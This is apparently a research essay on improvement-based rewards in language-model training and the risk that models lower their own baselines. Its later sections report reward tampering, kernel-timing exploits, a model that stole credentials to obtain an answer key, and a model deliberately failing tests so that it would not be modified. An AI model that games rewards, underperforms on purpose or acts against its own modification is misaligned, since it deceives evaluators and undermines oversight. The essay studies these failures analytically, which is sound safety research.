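A baseline can also affect the update without rewarding the model for lowering it. In a version of RLP that averaged rewards over two texts, the thoughts might score −1 and −2 for both texts, with a baseline of −3 for the first text and −1.5 for the second. The four rewards would be 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, with an average of 0.75. Both thoughts about the first text are above average, so training would reinforce even the worse one. The baseline distorts the update, so its decay would matter. But the update still gives no credit to the unassisted prediction, so it doesn't reward the model for making that prediction worse.

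### Drift, and the reported gain

Updates to the shared weights can still make the unassisted prediction drift. RLP is more prone to this than most pretraining because it includes no ordinary next-token training to keep that prediction stable.

Zhu and colleagues show how strongly two modes of one network can affect each other. They used Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering or skip the reasoning, depending on a few tokens in the prompt. They trained the models only in the mode without reasoning and rewarded right answers. On 90 competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in that mode rose from 17 to 43 per cent. Its answers grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common.

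Much of the gain seems to have come from the reasoning mode. Zhu and colleagues identified a small part of the network's internal activity that distinguishes the two modes. When they replaced just that part with the original model's values, 75 per cent of the gain disappeared. Replacing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

This is evidence of coupling, but it doesn't show which way RLP would move the unassisted prediction, because the training ran in the opposite direction and performance went up. It also reveals a problem with measuring unassisted performance, since a model that skips its separate reasoning step can still do some of that reasoning in its answer. RLP's baseline avoids this problem by scoring a single token, which leaves no room for written reasoning.

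The update ignores the baseline, but the reported gain can still mislead people. In the two-thought example, the average reward is 1.5 with one baseline and 0 with the other, for the same thoughts and the same training. The copy's average weights also lag behind the network's, so if the network has become better at prediction in general in the meantime, the reward counts that progress as a gain from the thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues warn that a decay set too high produces "artificially easy gains".

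They chose the decay by benchmark accuracy, which a weak baseline can't inflate. Choosing it by average reward would have favoured copies that predict badly, the selection problem described earlier.

### Did prediction without a thought get worse?

RLP raised the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's benchmark average from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent, while ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9. After identical further training on reasoning problems, the RLP model was still ahead, at 42.5 per cent against 39.9. With RLP, a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model improved from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent.

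RLP writes 16 thoughts for every trained token, which takes a lot of computation. To match that computation, Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained a comparison model on about 35 times as much text. In that test, RLP averaged 43.4 per cent and ordinary pretraining averaged 38.0 per cent.

None of these benchmarks separates performance with a thought from performance without one. A network that had become worse at predicting without a thought could score just as well if its thoughts made up the difference.

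The most relevant figure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the Qwen3 model's perplexity fell from 5.83 to 4.48. Hatamizadeh and colleagues present this as evidence that the model didn't get worse at predicting ordinary tokens. But they also credit the improvement to the model's thoughts, and they don't say whether it wrote any during the test.

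If the model didn't write thoughts during the test, its unassisted prediction improved considerably, although no update trained it directly. If it did, the figure isn't evidence about the baseline. The first reading is somewhat more likely, because writing a thought before every token of a long test set would have taken a lot of compute. Scoring the same tokens with and without thoughts, before and after training, would show which reading is right.

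### Other rewards for making text more likely

Several other methods reward reasoning for raising the likelihood of known text. Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, had a model write thoughts after every token of web text. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel, using a reward called VR-CLI. *RLPR* (2025), *NOVER* (2025) and *GeneralThinker* (2026) present methods for questions with a reference answer but only a crude automatic checker or none.

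| Method | What it subtracts | Does this cancel within a group? |
|---|---|---|
| RLP, Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Score without a thought, from a lagged copy | Yes |
| Quiet-STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | Average over the thoughts for the same token, from the current model | It is the group average |
| VR-CLI, Gurung and Lapata | Perplexity without a plan, from a frozen copy, as a ratio | No |
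| *RLPR* | Score without the reasoning, with the difference clipped | Not always |
| *NOVER*, *GeneralThinker* | No score without reasoning | Nothing to cancel |

Quiet-STaR shows that methods of this kind don't need RLP's unassisted baseline. Each thought's reward is the log-likelihood of the next few true tokens given that thought, minus the log of their average likelihood across all the thoughts, including that one. Zelikman and colleagues discard negative rewards, so a below-average thought gets no update instead of being made less likely. They found that this made training more stable, though they acknowledge that it may introduce some bias.

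Quiet-STaR also protects unassisted prediction better than RLP does. The model blends its predictions with and without the thought, and a separate loss trains it to predict the true tokens. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) makes unassisted prediction the goal, using a final stage of reinforcement learning to move the model back to predicting without thoughts.

In VR-CLI the baseline does affect the update. A copy of the model, frozen at the start of training, computes the perplexity of the true next chapter with the plan and without it. The gain is

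100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

The reward is 0 for a gain below 0.05 per cent, 0.5 for a gain up to 1 per cent, 0.9 up to 2 per cent, and 1 beyond that. Suppose the perplexity without a plan is 20, and two plans lower it to 19.9 and 19.7. Their gains are 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, so they earn 0.5 and 0.9, and training favours the second. If that baseline were 20.5, both gains would exceed 2 per cent, so both plans would earn 1 and the update would no longer distinguish them.

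But training can't change this baseline, because it depends only on the frozen copy, so Gurung and Lapata can compute it for every chapter in advance. The frozen copy also scores the chapter with the plan, so neither score measures the trained model's own ability to predict the chapter.

It is also less of a concern here if the frozen copy ends up too far from the trained model. The frozen copy will write the chapter, so a good plan is by definition one that helps that copy.

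*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) extends VR-CLI with a second subtracted term, which penalises a plan for making a random chapter from another book more likely. This term depends on the plan, so it doesn't cancel, and the model can earn reward by lowering it, as intended. A vague plan could raise the likelihood of almost any chapter, so to lower the term, the model has to write plans that fit the particular story.

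In RLPR, clipping determines whether the baseline cancels. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the method averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, subtracts a score computed without the reasoning, and clips the difference. Suppose clipping turns negative differences into zero, and two pieces of reasoning give averages of 0.3 and 0.5. With a baseline of 0.2, the rewards are 0.1 and 0.3, so the second has the higher advantage. With a baseline of 0.6, both rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

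So under such a rule, the better a model answers without reasoning, the fewer useful training questions it would get. The unassisted score therefore affects what the model learns, but the model isn't rewarded for lowering it unless the update also credits the answers that produced the score.

NOVER uses a lagged copy to compute the perplexity of the reference answer after each piece of reasoning, and the reward depends on how the samples in a group rank. *NOVER* raises the same objection to a frozen copy as RLP does, that it can diverge from the policy as the policy changes. But in RLP the lagged copy supplies only the baseline that drops out of the update, whereas in NOVER the lag can change the update, because the copy scores the reasoning and different weights could rank the samples differently.

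## Paying a model for what a tool adds

TACO, a method from Feng and colleagues, asks a vision-language model for an answer just before a tool call and another afterwards, then rewards the difference between the two. RLP's baseline cancels because it is the same for every sample in a group. TACO's baseline varies between samples, and the reasoning that determines it gets credit for the difference, so training could reward the model for lowering its own baseline.

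### Two answers around one call

The model reasons about the picture, writes a short Python program, receives the result, reasons again and gives its final answer. To find out what it would have answered without the tool, Feng and colleagues stop it just before it writes the program. They append the markers that end the reasoning and begin an answer, and the model completes the answer with its most likely tokens. They repeat this probe after the model has reasoned about the tool's output. If the model calls the tool several times, the second probe comes after the last call, so the difference between the two probes measures the combined effect of all the calls.

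In the published algorithm, the update trains the reasoning, the program and the final answer, but not the probe answers. It uses two group-relative advantages, and gates determine which parts of the text receive each one. The answer advantage reflects the correctness and format of the final answer and has a weight of 1. The tool advantage reflects the second probe's score minus the first's and has a weight of 0.15.

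| First probe, second probe | Value of the call | Reasoning before the call gets | Program and later reasoning get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right | +2 | Both advantages | Both advantages |
| Right, right | 0 | Both advantages | Tool advantage |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | Both advantages | Tool advantage |
| Right, wrong | −2 | Neither | Answer advantage |

The gates keep a useless call from getting credit for a right answer, and they spare good early reasoning the blame when a call spoils its answer. (The pseudocode in the appendix always gives the later reasoning the answer advantage, but it treats the early reasoning the same way.)

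The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1 per cent on twelve benchmarks. The best earlier agent of this kind in the comparison averaged 63.7.

### Rewarding the sum instead of the difference

In an ablation, Feng and colleagues rewarded the sum of the two probe scores instead of their difference. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0 to 67.5 per cent. During training, the reward for final answers rose fastest at first with the sum, then levelled off below that of ordinary GRPO with no tool reward. It stayed highest in the run that rewarded the difference.

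Their explanation is that the sum rewarded the model for writing its answer into the early reasoning, where both probes could copy it. The evidence is indirect, because the curve shows the reward for final answers, and answering earlier doesn't by itself raise that reward. But the explanation is plausible. A probe scores 1 only if its answer is right, so the sum is partly a direct reward for unassisted accuracy, and a model that settles on an answer before looking closely has less use for the tool. The chart-drawing model likewise almost stopped revising once its first attempts earned a direct reward.

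### Whether the first probe can fall

Feng and colleagues write that the difference "cannot be inflated this way", but they prove only a narrow version of the claim. They show that the difference stays the same if a change to the early reasoning adds the same amount to both probe scores, and that it is zero if both probes copy one answer. The proof doesn't cover a change that lowers only the first score. If the first probe goes from right to wrong while the second stays right, the value of the call rises from 0 to 2.

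A model can also increase its reward by giving no first answer. Feng and colleagues score an unreadable probe as 0, which they intend as neither a reward nor a penalty. But if the model then answers correctly, the tool call gets a reward of 1, compared with 0 when the first answer was already right.

Suppose all eight samples for a question end with a right answer in the correct format, and two of them had a wrong first probe. The answer advantage is then zero for all eight. The tool advantage is about 1.7 for the two with a wrong first probe and −0.6 for the other six. After weighting, these become 0.26 and −0.09. They apply to the reasoning before the tool call, so the update makes the reasoning that led to a wrong first answer more likely.

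When some final answers are wrong, the answer advantage pushes the other way, because good early reasoning usually helps the final answer. We can estimate the balance with the earlier formula, leaving out the gates and the division by standard deviations. If each unit of first-probe quality adds s units to the final answer, it changes the credit for the early reasoning by

−0.15 + 1.15s

This is positive when s exceeds 0.13, so the incentive to fail the first probe is much weaker than in the image model whose first answers collapsed.

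However, the model can fail the first probe without reasoning badly if it stops before it reaches an answer. In one published example, the question asks what fraction of six dogs' food one dog ate. The trained model reads all six amounts correctly from the table, remarks that people make mistakes when reducing fractions by hand, and leaves the sum to Python, which gives 16/197. A probe just before the program would have required the model to add six numbers without writing anything down. Using Python here may be sensible, and a single example can't show that training caused it. But this kind of reasoning lowers the first score without hurting the final answer, so s would be close to zero.

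Feng and colleagues also note that the difference has the form of a potential-based reward, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved leaves the best policy unchanged. They offer this only as a supporting argument. As with SCoRe's bonus, the proof doesn't apply, because TACO rewards only the step from the first probe to the second.

Nothing else in the design directly supports the first probe. It earns no reward of its own, and Feng and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the original model to zero. If the model answers without calling the tool, the tool advantage doesn't apply, but the model also gets no bonus for improving.

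They don't report how accurate the first probe was during training, although they compute its score for every sample that includes a tool call. Average output length fell from about 720 to 640 tokens. They attribute this to fewer tool calls, but less reasoning before each call would also shorten the output. When they varied the weight on the tool advantage from 0.05 to 0.5, the benchmark average stayed between 67.7 and 68.1 per cent. These scores are for the model with its tool, so they would be the same if the first probe had got worse and the tool had made up for it.

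One remedy would be to apply the tool advantage only to the program and the later reasoning, which come after the first probe and so cannot change its answer. The model could still learn whether a call is worth making, because it makes that decision after the probe.

### What ordinary tool training does to unassisted skill

Ma and colleagues made the measurement missing for TACO, though on models rewarded only for right answers. They saved a copy of each model every 80 updates during a run of 1,600 and tested every copy on the same six benchmarks, once with the crop-and-zoom tool and once with no mention of it in the prompt. The figures below are percentages and differ slightly from the averages elsewhere in the paper.

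| | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4 | 63.4 | 53.0 | 69.3 |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 |
| Failures without the tool that a call corrected | 9.7 | 13.2 | 41.1 | 36.6 |
| Successes without the tool that a call spoiled | 39.8 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 6.8 |

The last two rows count only questions on which the model called the tool. Unassisted accuracy rose by about 15 points in both models. Tool use improved mostly because calls spoiled far fewer answers that the model could get right alone. They corrected barely more of the answers it got wrong alone.

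The control runs, which used the same training without a tool, ended at 64.4 and 67.8 per cent unassisted, compared with 63.6 and 68.1 for the runs with a tool. Averaged over all the saved copies, the two kinds of run differed by less than two points. So access to the tool had little effect on unassisted skill when training rewarded right answers. An improvement reward could have a different effect, because a right unassisted answer would lower the model's reward.

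A reward for what the tool adds would also shrink as the model got better at answering alone. The tool can add correct answers only on questions that the model fails without it, and for Qwen3-VL the share of those questions fell from 47 to 31 per cent. A model that kept failing without the tool would keep more room to earn the reward.

Models trained with ordinary rewards sometimes fail to call a tool when they should, a problem that improvement rewards are meant to solve. Ma and colleagues examined 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and still got wrong when the tool was available. The trained model hadn't called the tool on 271 of them. The researchers checked 100 of those 271 by hand and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82.

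The way researchers remove the tool also affects the baseline. Before training, Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 53.0 per cent when the prompt didn't mention the tool, but 40.0 per cent when Ma and colleagues described the tool in the prompt and blocked its use. Measured against the lower score, the tool would appear to add 21 points instead of 8. TACO's first probe also interrupts a model that has been told about a tool, so TACO's baseline may be too low from the start, even if training never lowers it.

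Tool use can almost disappear while accuracy rises. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained a visual agent that already used a zoom tool on questions about three-dimensional space, rewarding right answers. The share of attempts that used the tool fell from about 20 per cent early in training to about 2 per cent, while accuracy rose to 59.2 per cent. An agent that never had the tool during this training reached 58.1 per cent. Rewarding tool use kept the agent calling the tool but raised accuracy only slightly.

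Kim and colleagues suggest that the tool served as scaffolding that helped the model explore early on and develop skills it could use without the tool. The 1.1-point lead over the agent that never had the tool weakly supports this. But if they are right, a shrinking gap can be a sign of success, and rewarding the gap would discourage it.

### Gains over plain retrieval

Some search agents avoid the problem by leaving the answers to a separate model. In *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model, the searcher, learns to find documents, and a fixed 14-billion-parameter model reads them and answers the question. The reward is called Gain Beyond RAG, where RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means giving a model retrieved documents to read before it answers. It equals the fixed model's accuracy with the searcher's documents minus its accuracy with the top three results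 for the original question. The searcher cannot affect the subtracted score, because it neither chooses those three results nor writes the answer.

The subtraction also has no effect during training. Jiang and colleagues compute the baseline in advance and keep only the questions where it is 0, which reduces the set from about 170,000 questions to 70,000. On those questions, the gain equals the accuracy of the new answer.

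The searcher needed only about 2,400 training examples. With Claude 3 Haiku writing the answers, it averaged 58.9 per cent on six sets of general questions, compared with 51.1 for plain retrieval. The average was 57.8 with documents found by Search-R1, a model trained on 170,000 examples to search and answer together. On five medical tests, the searcher averaged 76.6 per cent, compared with 74.6 for plain retrieval.

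These results support training a searcher against a fixed answer model, but they can't show whether subtracting a baseline helps. Because of the filter, training also never penalises the searcher for causing a wrong answer to a question that plain retrieval answers correctly. The higher averages suggest that this did little harm.

Mei, Yang and Chen (2025), in *AI-SearchPlanner*, keep all the questions. Their fixed answer model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, answers each question alone, with plain retrieval, and with the results of a trained 7-billion-parameter search planner. The main part of the planner's reward is

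½ + (score with the planner) − ½ × (the better of the two other scores)

A right answer gets a reward of 1.5 if both baselines failed and 1 if either succeeded. A wrong answer gets 0.5 or 0 in the same two cases. On any given question, the reward for a right answer is therefore exactly 1 higher than for a wrong one, whatever the baseline. Subtracting the baseline makes rewards higher on hard questions, but it doesn't change which answer the planner should aim for.

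Across seven sets of questions, the system averaged 59.7 per cent, compared with 53.9 for plain retrieval and 45.4 for the answer model alone. When Mei and colleagues replaced the answer model with DeepSeek-R1, the system averaged 64.8 per cent, compared with 62.0 for plain retrieval with the same model. The planner's searches therefore helped a model it hadn't trained with, which makes it less likely that the planner had only exploited quirks of the original answer model.

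Other designs measure the tool's benefit before training begins. In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), a fixed model answers each genomics question with every possible set of tools, including none. One of the methods compared there gives a tool selector a reward of 1 when its tools turn a wrong answer into a right one and −1 when they do the reverse. The score without tools is the same for every set, so subtracting it has no effect under GRPO, which compares rewards only within the same question. In *AdaTooler-V* (2025), a separate 72-billion-parameter model answers each question eight times with tools and eight times without, and the results determine which questions carry a bonus for tool use. The model being trained can't change those results, but a smaller model may need tools on questions that the larger one can answer without them.

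*SignRAG* (Rao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explicitly mentions the danger of a falling baseline. Its model translates sign-language videos using retrieved example translations. Part of the model's reward is the average log-probability of its own translation with the examples minus the same figure without them. A frozen copy of the model supplies the second figure, so that the model can't raise its reward by "artificially lowering its retrieval-free likelihood".

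The frozen copy prevents that, but the current model still supplies the first figure. If training makes the model more confident overall, the measured benefit of retrieval rises even when the examples contribute nothing. The model can also choose translations to which the frozen copy assigns a low probability. This is desirable when the translation needs an unusual word from the examples, and a separate reward for translation quality limits the cases where it is not.

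### Search agents that measure their own progress

An agent can supply its own baseline without the weakness in TACO if the credit goes to the right text. *A²TGPO* (2026) measures how much each search raises the trained model's own probability of the right answer. *CIGPO* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a frozen model and credits each gain only to the step that produced it. The probability before a step is fixed when the step begins, so nothing in that step can lower it. Even if early steps got credit for all later gains, those gains would sum to the last probability minus the first, and the first depends only on the question. TACO is more exposed to baseline lowering because its early reasoning determines the starting point of a gain it gets credit for.

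*AutoSearch* (2026) has the agent give an intermediate answer at each step and rewards the gain over its best earlier answer. The agent can't earn reward by damaging an answer and then repairing it, because restoring an earlier score adds none.

*OASES* (2026) rewards searches that make the question easier to answer, as measured by the model's answers. It also trains the model to get those answers right, which gives it a reason to keep the baseline high. *SAAS* (2026) trains the model on attempts with and without search but computes their advantages in separate groups. A bad attempt without search then gets a low advantage and can't raise the advantages of attempts with search.

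## Reward tampering and deliberate underperformance

Trial and error is enough to explain the falling baselines described so far, even if the model doesn't know how the reward works. But if a model can work out that a low score on one test will raise its reward, it can fail that test deliberately, even if no earlier update has rewarded it for doing so. It might also alter the stored score or the program that measures it.

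### Tracing a path from action to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a formal test in *Agent Incentives* for when an agent could gain by controlling part of its surroundings. They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from each variable, including the agent's decisions and rewards, to the variables it can affect. They prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a chain of arrows runs from a decision through that variable to a reward.

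For a model that answers twice and earns the difference, the diagram contains these chains:

first answer → baseline score → reward
first answer → final answer → assisted score → reward

The baseline score is on the first chain, so the model can have an incentive to control it.

The exact definition depends on what would happen if the decision affected only that one variable. For an improvement reward, we use the score of a throwaway first answer as the baseline and leave the final score unchanged. The reward rises, so the model has an incentive to control the baseline. The incentive exists even if a throwaway first answer would ruin the final answer, in which case the model does best by answering well both times. The diagram can't show which causal chain affects the reward more, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. That comparison requires numbers, such as the slope calculated earlier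 from the reward weights.

They also show how a redesign can remove an incentive. A system rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends can gain by making users' opinions more extreme, because users with extreme opinions may be easier to predict. The designers could instead reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts might still change opinions, but the changed opinions would no longer affect the reward.

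*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of diagram to analyse tampering. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself, including its code and the feedback that trains it, or with the function's input, so that the reward is based on false information about the world.

Their examples use a small grid in which an agent earns reward for pushing diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, stepping on certain squares switches the value of a diamond or a rock between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both values to +1 and then push all the diamonds and rocks into the goal area. In another version, the reward function uses only the four squares in the agent's view, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view.

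In these terms, failing a baseline test on purpose is closer to tampering with the input than with the function.

Everitt and colleagues warn that a causal diagram can rule out an incentive but never establish one, since an arrow only means that one thing may affect another. Their remedies therefore remove paths from the diagram. One remedy scores the agent with the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed policy had acted instead, because the agent can't influence what that policy would have done. Measuring a baseline on a frozen copy of a model relies on the same idea.

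Another remedy is to judge future outcomes by the current reward function, which is already fixed when the agent acts. The step-by-step progress rewards for search agents have a similar protection.

### Incentives, intentions and separate runs

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intentions from incentives. An intention concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, while an incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain from control over something. Both require a path from the decision to the reward. In one of the earlier collapses, the image model's first answers got worse because of an incentive in its reward, but nothing in the training curves shows an intention.

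The diagram also depends on which rewards belong to the agent. Suppose a model answers some questions alone and others with a tool, in separate runs, and the training update excludes the solo answers. A bad solo answer lowers the baseline for a different run, so the model has a reason to fail only if it pursues reward across runs rather than just within its current one.

This weakens the safeguard of leaving the baseline answers out of the update, which worked well against underperformance learned by trial and error. A model that already acts to raise its reward in later runs can still fail the baseline test deliberately, and the update won't directly correct that. The same applies to RLP's lagged copy, since a network that got worse at predicting without first generating a thought would face a lower baseline many updates later.

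### Models that tampered with their rewards

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic led by Carson Denison tested whether mild gaming could develop into reward tampering. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in ways ranging from flattering users to altering a checklist. Then they gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model overwrote the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730, and in 7 of those it also altered tests that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

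Cheating became far more common once models worked as agents on long programming tasks. In one task from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a model must speed up a program that fine-tunes another model while keeping the resulting weights nearly the same. The scorer times the program and compares its weights with stored ones, so a model can get an excellent score by copying the stored weights without any training. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* says METR reported in 2025 that models cheated on this task almost 100 per cent of the time. This trick depends on leaving the stored weights intact, because the copy has to match them.

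The strongest recent evidence about how cheating spreads comes from Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production training environments that they knew allowed cheating. They meant this to approximate a real training run without Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating.

The model learned to cheat in training and then went further in simulated tests, where it would tamper with its own reward function. It also stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Its written reasoning strongly emphasised satisfying the grader or scoring highly. The checkpoint that training started from never made unauthorised attacks.

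The model carried its cheating into situations it hadn't trained on, so a similar model might lower a baseline the first time it encountered one, without the many rewarded samples that trial and error needs. However, Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the model pursued reward beyond the current episode. A model that pursues reward only within an episode would have a reason to write a bad first answer when both answers share a reward, but not when a separate run sets the baseline and earns nothing from the gap between the answers.

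OpenAI uses the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that use it to protect some other goal. Training checkpoints of several frontier models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader wants, so such reasoning isn't confined to a model deliberately trained on faulty tasks. To lower its own baseline, a model would also have to work out that a lower score in one place increases the reward in another.

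Ordinary tests may not detect such a model. The model that Qi and colleagues trained appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaviour. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. A model could likewise do its best on ordinary capability tests and fail only those it recognised as setting its baseline.

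### Speed-ups measured against a reference

GPU kernels, which are programs that run on graphics processors, are a natural place to look for baseline tampering. Researchers often score a new kernel by its speed-up, which is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new kernel. A model could increase this ratio by making its own kernel faster or by making the reference slower.

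*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella et al., 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with such a reward. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed-up over the reference, and an incorrect one earned nothing. If the reference and the new kernel both take 10 milliseconds, the reward is 1.3. Cutting the kernel's time to 5 milliseconds raises the reward to 2.3, and so would slowing the reference to 20 milliseconds. Slowing the reference has no limit comparable to the one that hardware sets on kernel speed.

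Most of the cheating that researchers have recorded took easier forms. Some of the models that Baronio and colleagues tried copied or called the reference instead of writing a kernel. This earned a reward of about 1.3, compared with 0.8 for a correct kernel running at half the reference's speed. Copying must have had a large advantage early in training, because the untrained model's best kernel in a series of eight attempts averaged only 0.08 times the reference's speed, counting failures as zero. The final training run gave no reward for copying or calling the reference.

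*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheating in training, including direct calls to the existing operation and kernels whose results the program ignores. Both use the reference implementation to compute the result without changing its speed.

In an early training run described in *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of the 250 programs a model generated moved work to a queue that the timer didn't measure, which produced a false 18-fold speed-up overall. The model also learned to reduce the settings that determined how much work the program had to do.

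*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that automatic checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent of the total, from agents solving kernel tasks. In 6.4 per cent of submissions, the agent had used less precise arithmetic than the task required. Another 3.3 per cent replaced timing functions so that they reported low running times, 2.5 per cent hid work from the timer, and 1.6 per cent stored correct outputs during the correctness check and replayed them during timing. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes apparent speed-ups of more than 1,000 times, some of them from replaying stored outputs.

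| What the submission did | Where it appeared | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or called the reference | Baronio and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* | Who wrote the working code |
| Hid work from the timer | *CUDA-L1*, *SOL-ExecBench* | The submission's measured time |
| Replaced timing functions | *SOL-ExecBench* | The submission's measured time |
| Replayed stored outputs | *SOL-ExecBench*, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* | The submission's work |
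| Shrank the problem or the precision | *CUDA-L1*, *SOL-ExecBench* | The submission's work |

None of these recorded exploits slowed the reference program or lengthened its measured time. They come from a handful of projects, so such a case may well exist elsewhere. The known tampering with speed-up rewards is a reason to worry about measurement in general, but it isn't evidence that models lower baselines.

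Replacing a timing function comes closest, because an evaluator may use the same function for both programs. If it timed the reference after loading the submission, the false clock would shorten both times, and the ratio might hardly change. The false clock would raise the ratio only if it treated the two programs differently or if the evaluator had already recorded the reference's time. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on another type of processor, protects its timing and profiling tools while it loads and runs a submission, and rejects runs in which those tools can no longer be trusted.

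The learning rule also affects whether training would reinforce slowing the reference. Suppose four correct kernels take 10, 10, 10 and 5 milliseconds. Their speed-ups are 1, 1, 1 and 2 if the reference takes 10 milliseconds, and 2, 2, 2 and 4 if it takes 20. After GRPO's usual scaling, the advantages are the same in both cases. Training therefore wouldn't reinforce slowing a reference shared by the whole group, at least while all the kernels are correct. But if each submission could slow its own copy of the reference, those that did would get higher advantages.

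A model can also distort a comparison without altering any code. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, describes a model that ran the same program repeatedly in the hope of a low reading. The model's notes included "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low".

If two identical programs take 10 milliseconds on average and each reading can be off by 5 per cent either way, comparing the slowest reading of the baseline with the fastest reading of the other program gives an apparent speed-up of 10.5/9.5, or about 1.11. The recorded case involved selecting only fast readings. A model that could choose among readings of its baseline could also select slow ones.

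Models also cheat on speed outside artificial puzzles. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes frontier models exploiting the evaluation setup in GSO, a benchmark of realistic code-optimisation problems.

### When the same model writes and grades

An improvement score can also go wrong without tampering or training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model judged the essays, giving feedback and a score after each round, and people scored them by the same written criteria.

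The model and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The model's scores then rose and levelled off at a high value, while the human scores fell in the last round. So the measured gain was false because the model overrated the later essays, not because it underrated the original ones. When the same model scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones.

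Shared context seems to have mattered most. The gap between the judge's scores and the human raters' scores was clear when writer and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. The gap was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two roles apply the same mistaken standard for good writing, so the writer drifts toward essays that the judge overrates.

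When an improvement reward relies on the trained model's own judgement, the gap between the baseline score and the later score can grow without any real improvement, even if the first answer is scored accurately. Checking only the baseline wouldn't reveal this.

### Failing a test on purpose

A model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without access to the scoring program. *Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether Kimi K2.6, an open-weight reasoning model, would fail ordinary data-analysis questions when a high score counted against it.

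The instructions at the start of each conversation gave the model the goal of helping as many users as possible. They said that the developers would modify any version that scored highly on tests of dangerous abilities, and that the modified version could no longer pursue that goal. They also told the model to underperform covertly on such tests and to use its full ability on everything else.

In the plain condition, the model then received only a question. In the other, it also received a note presenting the question as part of a test of whether the model could sabotage research. According to the note, the model had already reached the limit of ten right answers and needed to score low on this question to stay in use.

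Haroen and colleagues counted an answer as sandbagging only if it was wrong and another model, reading the whole transcript, judged that Kimi had answered wrongly on purpose. They also counted only questions that the same version of the model had answered correctly in the plain condition, so lack of ability doesn't explain the failures.

The model sandbagged on 43 per cent of the questions with the note and on none without it. Haroen and colleagues then fine-tuned it on invented documents that said the test was real and a high score would have bad consequences. Afterwards it sandbagged on 96 per cent of the questions with the note, and still on none without it.

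The model's written reasoning helps explain the increase. Before the fine-tuning, the model doubted the note in half of the attempts and sandbagged in only about 6 per cent of those. It accepted the note in 42 per cent of the attempts and sandbagged in about 95 per cent of those. So the model was already willing to fail, given the instructions, and the fine-tuning mostly removed its doubt, raising acceptance of the note to 96 per cent of attempts.

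The effect held across six variants that changed the organisation in the story, the form of the note, or both. Across these variants, the rate rose from 47 to 86 per cent.

This is better evidence of deliberate failure than the learning curves from the image and code models, because the same model succeeded without the note and its reasoning explained the failures. But the motive came from the instructions. Haroen and colleagues had first searched 13 open-weight models for one that would hide its aims from evaluators without such instructions. None did so reliably in their tests, though those tests didn't cover deliberately low scores.

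### How far the result carries over to a baseline test

The Kimi experiment shows that a current model can fail selected questions while maintaining its performance on others, and that whether it does so can depend on what it believes about the consequences. The experiment did not reward improvement, so it doesn't show that training with such a reward would produce sandbagging.

In training, the model would have to identify the baseline test without a note explaining the consequences of a low score. Some designs make this fairly easy. If a prompt promises a second attempt, the model can infer that its first answer isn't final, though perhaps not that the reward subtracts the first score. TACO instead interrupts the model without warning to get its baseline answer. RLP has a copy of the network score a single token without writing anything, which gives it little opportunity to plan.

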